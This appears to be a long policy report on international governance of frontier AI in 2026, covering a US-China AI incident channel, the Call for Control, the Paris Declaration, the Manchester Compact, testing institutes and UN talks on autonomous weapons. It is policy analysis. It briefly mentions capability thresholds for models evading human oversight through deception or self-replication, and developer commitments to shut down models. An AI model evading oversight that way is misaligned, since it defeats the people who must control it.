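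Each of these steps is harder with AI than it was with missiles. Armed forces usually know where their missiles are, but OpenAI's staff did not know about the Hugging Face break-in for several days. A useful warning also reveals what a new model can do and where its safeguards failed, and the rival receiving it may not believe it. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Kratsios accused Chinese entities in a White House memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI. Bessent said in November that hackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks.

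Frequent, harmless messages could build some trust, as the hourly tests did. The two offices could also run drills and report minor incidents, so that they are used to answering each other before they face a serious one. The United States and China have had a defence hotline since 2008, but China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert.

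### Why start with the states that have the technology

The best argument for direct deals is that the United States and China have most of the world's frontier developers and computing power. A rule would cover nearly all frontier development if both countries accepted it, but would miss a large part if either refused. Two governments can also discuss secret weaknesses in their models that they would not describe to 193 UN delegations.

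Nuclear diplomacy offers some support for direct deals. After years of wider talks in Geneva failed to produce a test ban, American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the 1963 treaty in Moscow in less than two weeks. They then opened it to every state, and more than 100 signed. But the treaty did not bring in the next most capable states, France and China, which kept testing in the atmosphere.

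The administration's second argument is that regulation could slow both innovation and defence. Bessent said that a technological lead for American laboratories was the best protection against dangerous Chinese models. The argument has some merit, because defenders need strong models to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, and a long licensing process could delay those models. It is much weaker against incident reporting, which does not delay releases.

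Some American developers do not share the fear of regulation either. In September 2026 Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access. Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the fears overblown. Kratsios could answer that large companies like rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. That is a fair reason to limit duties to frontier developers, which can afford to comply, but not to reject common rules.

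A third argument is that American voters can remove a president who regulates AI badly but cannot vote out a UN body. Many of the governments that would help choose that body's members do not hold free elections. This objection is strong against an agency that could write new rules by itself, but weaker against a treaty, which elected American officials would have to approve first. National control has a similar problem, since people in other countries, such as Australians, have no vote on how the United States supervises OpenAI.

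### Everyone else

Australia's experience shows the main gap in a bilateral system. Australia would have received no warning even if the US–China channel had existed in June 2026 and worked perfectly. A government outside the arrangement also has no say in what counts as an incident, and two competitors may well prefer a narrow definition that spares them both embarrassment.

Supporters of direct deals can reply that outsiders benefit anyway if the two leading powers make their models safer, and that the United States can open similar channels to its allies. Both points are reasonable, but models will become safer only if the exchange about testing changes practice, and Trump was reluctant to add guardrails even when he agreed to the channel. Linking every pair among 20 countries would also take 190 direct lines, whereas a shared system would need one contact point in each country. Countries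 on poor terms with both powers might get no link.

### Deals that either side can drop

The September arrangement is a political understanding, so either government can abandon it without notice and without breaking international law. The Geneva talks of 2024 ended after a single round, and the new dialogue could end early too. The dialogue also depends on the trade relationship, because it began inside the trade consultations, and the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A new fight over tariffs or chips could easily stop the AI talks.

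Much also depends on Trump and Xi personally. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem." They met three times in 2026 before December and expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, but Trump's term ends in January 2029. But Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

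Informal deals can last if both sides keep finding them useful. A short memorandum that no legislature had to approve set up the 1963 US-Soviet hotline, which stayed in use after the Soviet Union collapsed. But the hotline had permanent equipment and staff, and both governments feared the same catastrophe. Xi has publicly asked for joint work on AI safety, but Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" in September. Until the US-China channel has an office and a budget, a treaty's formal withdrawal procedure offers other states more protection than the two presidents' goodwill.

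### What the midterm elections can change

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January 2027. They will then be able to decide whether to fund the channel, hold hearings on it, and summon officials and executives. They could also pass a law requiring developers to report serious incidents to the government, attached to a spending or defence bill that Trump would find hard to veto. Such a law would help the channel more than another summit would, because the United States cannot warn China or Australia about an incident its own officials do not know about.

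The president conducts diplomacy, so Trump still decides how the United States votes at the UN, whether it uses its veto there and whether it signs a treaty. A Democratic majority in Congress can urge him to negotiate a treaty but cannot make him, and no party has the 67 Senate seats needed to guarantee a treaty's approval by itself. Overriding a presidential veto of legislation takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

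Individual US states can also take some action. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that California could begin building trust and rules while the federal government moved more slowly. The state can regulate developers within its borders, but the US Constitution forbids it to make treaties with other countries.

The election could also push Trump towards quicker deals. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng that both governments might prefer to start with farm trade, which is easier than AI and would help Trump in agricultural states where Republicans had lost seats.

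## Coalitions of willing states that set standards first

Most governments have no part in the deals between the United States and China, and a UN treaty could take many years. Norway, Finland, Canada, France and Britain have therefore backed an approach in which states that already agree adopt standards for frontier AI now and others join later. They work through summits, declarations and small groups such as the G7. The resulting texts are voluntary, and most give the UN little or no role.

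### The AI summits since 2023

Britain hosted the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together but set no standards.

Ministers went further in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, including the points at which a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without precautions. The capabilities they gave as examples were helping someone obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight through deception or self-replication. They wanted proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. China attended but did not sign.

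Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, also made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no shared thresholds. France had widened the subject to inclusive and sustainable AI, and 60 countries signed the final statement, including China and India, according to BusinessCloud. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and the British government said the text "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security". In New Delhi a year later, the United States endorsed a voluntary declaration while rejecting global governance of AI. The summits attracted more countries over time, partly because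 the hosts had moved away from severe risks.

### The G7, from Hiroshima to Évian

G7 leaders said in Hiroshima in May 2023 that technical standards for AI should reflect "shared democratic values", according to Global Government Forum's *G7 leaders ‘take stock’ of AI amid calls for shared governance standards*. The Hiroshima process that followed produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers, and since 2025 the OECD has published companies' own reports on how they apply it. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada can advance international AI governance at the G7* points out that taking part does not mean anyone has endorsed a company's practices, and proposes a council of outside experts and interested groups to review the reports.

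The G7 updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but its leaders did not mention the process in their texts at Évian, France, the following month, according to Tanner and colleagues. The leaders had a more urgent problem because on 12 June, three days before the summit, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds. Bitter (2026) reports in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the company shut them down worldwide without notice.

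Other G7 members could see how much they depended on American decisions, and it is hard to press the United States for strict rules while asking it for access to its models. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said it was in the "mutual interest" of both sides for European citizens and companies to be able to use the best models safely, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

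The heads of several AI companies joined the leaders for lunch on the last day. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), citing a CNBC source, reports that Amodei wanted a coalition that would cooperate on access to frontier models and trade in chips, and would exclude China. The lunch produced no binding commitments, and several accounts described it as a conversation rather than a negotiation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

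The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the technology's opportunities and risks, and a group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". They set no testing standard or capability threshold. The G7 has plenty of expertise, but its members must all agree, so the United States can block stronger text. Norway, Finland and France made their next attempts outside the G7.

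### What the Call for Control asks for

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a short appeal before the General Assembly's main week. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed it. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three requests:

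1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

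Press reports that called this a demand for binding oversight overstated it. The word "binding" does not appear. The leaders do want "mandatory" testing, but they ask companies for it and do not promise the legislation needed to make it a legal duty. Their proposal to explore an institution does not commit anyone to creating one. It also leaves open whether the institution would belong to the UN and whether states would have to follow its standards.

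Some of the exaggeration comes from small changes of verb. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a possible body to "supervise" models and "verify compliance". But an institution could "enable" verification just by developing methods and training people, while national regulators did the checking. Stubb went a little further than the text he had signed, encouraging UN members to act so that such institutions would exist (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Støre added that frontier development must proceed at a pace that lets people keep control, but the Call does not ask anyone to slow down.

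The Call's most original idea is to convene states when an AI model reaches a capability threshold. For example, one threshold might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. If a developer's tests showed that a new model could do this, the institution would call a meeting where governments would compare the evidence and decide what to do. At present, such a meeting depends on luck, such as France holding the Security Council presidency in September. But the Call does not set any thresholds or say who would have to report that a model had crossed one.

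Eleven of the 20 countries are European. Kenya and South Africa are the only African signatories, and no Latin American country signed. Kazakhstan signed, although it had already joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Stanciuc listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent, so neither of the two leading AI powers supported the Call.

### What the Paris Declaration commits its signatories to

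Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. They agreed on a longer text, which the Élysée published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands published a version the next day, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face.

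The list changed quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the evening of the meeting, listed only six governments but ten companies, the tenth being Japan's Sakana AI. It also listed four civil society supporters, including Bengio's organisation LawZero.

#### Evaluation

Signatory governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would focus on loss of control and on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories will also publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository, which could include stress test results and methods for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). A small country's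 ministry could then compare models without testing them itself, although the signatories decide which results are too sensitive to publish.

#### Accountability

The signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This promise adds little in a country whose authorities have not set or recognised any.

The developers' own promises are more specific. They commit to disclosing what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks, and to having a way to shut down any model within their control, "including during training and internal use". That phrase covers the conditions in which the Hugging Face breach began, which a ban on selling untested models does not, but the promise still depends on someone noticing the problem in time.

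The developers' commitment to independent evaluation is much weaker. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in ways consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already gives outside evaluators limited access could plausibly claim that it does not have to change anything.

Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, but they only "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

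#### Incidents

The signatories commit in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning. On the details, they only recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text sets no deadline or contact point, and it does not clearly require a company to warn a foreign government.

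If the Paris Declaration had existed in June 2026, Australia could have complained that OpenAI's warning was not "timely", but it would have had no agreed deadline to cite. In September, Altman and Amodei had asked the Security Council for stronger arrangements than their companies agreed to in November. Australia, Germany and Singapore had all signed the Call for Control but did not sign the declaration.

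#### Missing thresholds and missing names

The signatories of the French and Dutch versions want urgent results on "verification", a word missing from Canada's earlier version. Adding it changes little, because none of the commitments specifies who would verify what.

*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although Bessent took part in the discussions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. The criticism is fair, because the text sets no shared limits on risk, two and a half years after ministers in Seoul agreed to develop them.

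### The network of testing institutes

The promises about evaluation depend on public bodies that can test frontier models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects these bodies. It began in 2024 with AI safety institutes from nine countries and the EU. The founders included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. Britain now coordinates the network, according to DSIT, the British technology ministry. Adam Beaumont, then interim director of Britain's AI Security Institute, said the focus would be on helping partners develop rigorous and practical tests.

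Two institutes can test the same model and reach different conclusions. One may give it better tools, allow it more attempts or score its answers more generously. To find the cause, they can run the same test, compare their records and change one part of the procedure at a time. They can then agree on a method that gives similar results wherever it is used.

The network cannot ban a model or force a developer to hand one over, but the signatories of the Paris Declaration recognise that it can help make results more comparable and accessible across regions. A capability threshold is of little use if a model crosses it in tests at a London laboratory but not at a Tokyo one. Governments that disagree about regulation can still usefully do this slow technical work together.

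### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain's attitude has changed several times. It hosted the Bletchley summit, refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in 2025, was absent from the Call for Control and then joined the Paris Declaration. In 2027 it will chair the G20, a group of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would put AI at the centre of the UK's G20 presidency and seek common global principles and standards, according to *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (B.T., 2026). *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he presented Britain as an "honest broker". Burnham also said that governments, not technology companies, must make the biggest decisions about AI, according to *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*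 (Koopman, 2026).

On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact. The official account is the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants states to agree on four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
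- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute was to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluations.

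On the same day, at Burnham's request, the institute published a letter warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The guardrail on human control would therefore be hard to meet, because "AI does what we want" is for now a research aim. A government could, however, require quick incident reports and access for independent experts next year.

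Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain plans to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. This order avoids driving developers elsewhere, but it weakens Britain's position because Burnham will be asking other governments to accept duties that he has not yet imposed at home. His government does know how to write a precise duty, since its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require serious attacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours.

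The G20 is also an odd place for a coalition of the willing, since its members include the United States, China, Russia and India. Their membership would solve the problem of missing powers if Burnham succeeded, but the G20 works by consensus, which carries the same risk of weak wording as UN talks. The institute's standards may be more useful than the compact, because willing governments could adopt them even if the G20 did not.

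The various efforts also treat the UN very differently:

| Initiative | Participants | Main result or aim | Role for the UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 statement, June 2026 | Seven rich democracies, with the support of three partner countries | Further talks on finance and cyber risks | None in the paragraph on AI |
| Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission | Testing, shared incident reports and a possible institution | UN members would explore the institution |
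| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | A common evaluation framework and means of shutting models down | Only a mention of the Security Council's September meeting |
| International Network | National testing bodies and the EU | Comparable tests | No formal role |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they agree | Four guardrails and new standards | None in the official announcement |

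### Why start without everyone?

A coalition can act soon after an incident, while its members are still worried. Støre and Stubb published their Call ten weeks after the Hugging Face breach ended, and the Paris Declaration came seven weeks after that. Neither needed a UN mandate or a vote in any parliament. Wyckoff (2025) argued in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that only networked, distributed cooperation can respond to the pace of AI. But the missing thresholds show that governments can adopt a text quickly and still avoid its most difficult subject for years.

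Expertise is a better reason for coalitions to set standards first. The few governments that can test a frontier model can write a usable standard without first negotiating with nearly 200 delegations. Companies can also sign a declaration, unlike a treaty, and make their own promises in it. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (February 2026), a paper from the T7, the think-tank group that advises the G7, proposed that like-minded economies develop, evaluate and govern advanced models together. It also recommended that G7 members review one another's progress under the Hiroshima process.

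Supporters hope that other states will then adopt the first group's standards, and this has happened before. Brookings points to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. It began with 16 members, and more than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards. The UN helped to spread them in 2005, when the Security Council urged every UN member to follow them.

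The task force's members controlled the main financial centres, so a country on its blacklist found it harder to do business abroad. The Call's signatories have no comparable control over frontier AI, which limits the precedent. Their closest equivalent is control over access to the EU's market, which American developers want, but European governments also want American models, as they made clear at Évian.

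The UN could be useful in this plan without writing the standards. At a July 2026 meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised, one participant compared its most plausible role to an orchestra conductor's, coordinating existing institutions rather than creating new frameworks. The Call goes further, since its signatories would let UN members consider a new institution. France clearly sees no conflict between working inside and outside the UN, because it took AI to the Security Council in September and hosted its own meeting in November.

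### Rules written by a few

Many governments will object that nobody consulted them. Bitter concluded that the G7's approach excludes China and leaves open whether it can claim universal legitimacy. A country invited to join a declaration later can accept the text or stay out, but it cannot negotiate the wording. Developing countries have received similar invitations before, on trade, tax and technology.

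The coalition's supporters can answer that both texts were open to new endorsements, and that the signatories already include Kenya, South Africa and Sierra Leone. In the Call, the leaders also say they want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". This is a good answer for testing methods, which any country can use or ignore, but it is less convincing for capability thresholds. If a threshold decided which models a company could export, countries that had no part in setting it could lose access to a technology they need. Those countries should take part before the coalition sets the threshold, even if that causes a delay.

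### Companies at the table

Some people who otherwise like the coalition approach worry about company influence. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, described the AI companies at Évian as "quasi-diplomatic players", almost equal in status to national leaders. The companies have an obvious interest in replacing many national laws with one mild standard. Brookings warned that purely technical standards would solve the companies' problem while letting governments appear to act.

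Brookings nevertheless recommended accepting the executives' offer, provided that governments and civil society join the process and the result is enforceable. Altman similarly told the leaders at Évian, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Governments cannot keep companies out altogether, because companies have the models, the test results and most of the people who understand them.

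The Paris Declaration is mixed evidence. Its promise of a shutdown mechanism during internal use is a real concession, because it applies inside a developer's own laboratory. Its commitment on independent evaluation is so heavily qualified that it reads as if it were written to protect the companies' current arrangements, though it is not public who asked for that wording. A simple safeguard would be to let companies advise on standards and sign their own promises, but have governments alone decide what counts as meeting them.

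### Without Washington and Beijing

The absence of the United States and China is the most serious weakness. Supporters can point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in Paris even though the US government did not. The companies' promises cover a large part of frontier development, and the government did not stop them from signing.

But the group still lacks the members that matter most. Both powers signed at Bletchley in 2023, but neither joined the Call or the Paris Declaration. Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and Zhipu AI made the Seoul commitments in 2024, but none was on the Paris list of 10 November. The comparison is imperfect because the texts differ, and the Paris promises on shutdown and disclosure may have put some companies off. It still counts against the assumption that outsiders will join once a standard exists.

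States may need a practical reason to join a coalition, such as easier access to a market or warnings that only participants receive. Burnham could begin with incident reporting, which the United States and China have already agreed to discuss with each other. If neither country will share incident warnings with the other G20 members, they are unlikely to let outside experts check their developers.

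## How UN talks and state-led declarations have fared on military AI

Governments have tried both routes for longer on military AI than on frontier AI. Talks on autonomous weapons began at the UN in Geneva in 2014, and groups of states have written their own declarations since 2023. Neither route had produced a binding rule by the end of 2026.

### The expert group in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties and a separate protocol for each type of weapon it restricts. The parties, rather than a UN body, make the decisions. But UN staff run the meetings and the General Assembly passes resolutions about them every year, so diplomats treat the CCW as the UN route.

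The convention has worked before. In 1995 its parties banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, and 111 states had joined that protocol by May 2026, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*, 2026). But the parties have not adopted a new protocol since 2003, when they adopted one on explosive remnants of war (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

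Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. But consensus helps to keep the United States, Russia, China and India in the same talks, which matters because armies are reluctant to accept limits that their rivals escape. Japan argued in 2024 that no rule would be effective without the states that have the most advanced technology.

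A group of governmental experts has led the work since 2017. Most of the experts are diplomats, and any party can send a delegation. In 2023 the parties asked the group to draft the elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each session in response to delegations' comments. This method lets a group make progress without needing formal agreement until the end, but it also gives each government several years to remove words it dislikes.

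### What the group agreed in September 2026

The group met twice in 2026, in March and from the end of August. In early September nearly 130 states agreed on a text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target, and cause death, without an operator stepping in. It excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing.

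Under the text, armed forces should use such weapons only within a responsible human chain of command, and responsibility for an attack "cannot be transferred to machines". They should limit each operation's scale, target types, duration and area, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against bias in data and models, and against people trusting a machine's judgement too readily.

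Russia and the United States both accepted this text, which is an achievement. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, noted that the group had only confirmed general principles and not agreed on the content of any ban or restriction. Suppose an army releases a drone to hunt armoured vehicles for an hour over ten square kilometres. The text calls for suitable limits on time and area but does not specify whether these limits are suitable. The ICRC wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The second proposal had wide support, but the final text did not include it.

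### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years. At the seventh, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, they had to decide what the group should do next. 日本時事新聞 compared the main proposals with the result.

| Proposal | What to write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First edition by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
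| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal nature is still open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal early in the week, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold publishes his newsletter through Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but he gives the most detailed account of how the proposal failed. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in brackets. "Consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

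The majority kept making concessions through Friday night. At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", wording that no longer promised a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. By half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions. Delegates said the head of Russia's delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

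Russia held that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States argued in a paper of 4 November that governments could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that careful use of autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about civilians is plausible for a weapon that aims more accurately than a tired soldier, but it is not an argument against banning weapons whose behaviour the user cannot predict.

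The result is a small step forward, because the group will now write an instrument and not just its elements. Its 2028 report will also recommend whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. But that report also requires consensus, so either power can block the recommendation. The Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while admitting that some would see the glass as half empty. Guterres had wanted a binding deal under way by the end of 2026.

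### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly's majority votes show how isolated the opponents are. Every member state has a seat on its First Committee, which votes on disarmament texts before the full Assembly does.

| Subject and date | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
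| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 (First Committee) | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Military AI, December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | North Korea and Russia, judging by the First Committee vote |
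| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

The 2023 count comes from Human Rights Watch (2024), and the December 2025 votes come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

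The General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons have become more demanding without losing much support. The 2024 resolution set up informal talks in New York (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). In 2025 the Assembly asked the CCW's parties to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations", and in 2026 the First Committee asked them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". India voted against the resolution in 2023, abstained in 2024, and did neither in 2025.

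China abstained in 2024, 2025 and 2026, including in the vote on whether to negotiate on autonomous weapons through the UN. Yet three days after the Geneva conference ended, China's ambassador Fu Cong warned the Security Council that AI and unmanned systems could escalate conflicts, and again called the UN "the main channel" for governing technology, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

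The United States voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 but against one in 2025. The Assembly's first resolution on the subject, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), mostly affirmed that international law applies and encouraged states to work on the risks. The 2025 text was also mild but added three days of informal talks. American diplomats objected that the talks risked starting down the "unwelcome and unhelpful path" to a global governance regime (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). When the talks took place in Geneva in June 2026, the United States stayed away and Russia opposed any binding measure (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

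### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The General Assembly did not take up military AI until 2024. Before that, governments discussed it in several groups outside the UN, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The main one was REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Both countries then brought the subject to the Assembly, so part of the UN's agenda came from a state-led process.

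| Summit | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Russia endorsed none of the three texts, and the hosts did not invite it to The Hague. The texts became more specific over time. The first was a general call for responsible use, the second described practical steps, and the third set out 20 principles on matters such as chains of command, testing, training and sharing information about national oversight.

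The United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the Hague summit. After consulting other governments, it published a revised version that November with ten measures. Endorsing states should, for example, review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their working lives, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China, Russia or India.

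The United States, which wrote the declaration, had to change little to follow it, because the Pentagon had updated its own directive on autonomous weapons a month before the launch and already required most of these measures. In February 2023 the United States had also proposed that states keep human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the November version omits this.

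The endorsing states held their first full meeting in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups to compare national practice. This was useful to armed forces that had no policy of their own. However, the declaration has no secretariat or reporting requirement, and the administration that issued it left office ten months after the meeting.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

President Biden and President Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to both governments, affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The one-sentence affirmation was the first time the two countries had said this together.

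The sentence covers the decision to use a weapon, but not the steps before it. An AI system could still filter radar data, classify it as an attack and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to agree or refuse. The statement also does not define human control, and neither side can check what the other has built into its command system.

Neither government has publicly withdrawn the statement, so it remains a political commitment, but it has had little support since. When the General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems in December 2025, the United States voted against, along with Russia, Britain and France. Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so they presumably objected more to the Assembly making the demand than to the principle. The closest thing to a renewal of the statement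 is the understanding on major military operations that Bessent described after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

### The two routes compared

| | UN route | State-led route |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 128 parties to the CCW, including every major military power | 58 states for the Political Declaration, and 35 for the latest REAIM text |
| Precision | Limits on targets, time and area, with no figures and no agreed bans | Good practice for all military AI, with no figures |
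| Time taken | 12 years to agreed elements, and at least two more to a decision on legal form | Nine months from the declaration's launch to its revised version |
| Visible change in practice | None that outsiders can attribute to the talks | Working groups, and little else in public |

The UN route does better on participation than its reputation suggests. Russia has accepted the September text but no state-led declaration on military AI. The two routes also produced fairly similar content. Both cover legal responsibility, human oversight, testing or safeguards, and a means of switching a system off, though the UN text is narrower and so a little more exact. The state-led declaration covered many of the same points almost three years earlier, without Russia or China.

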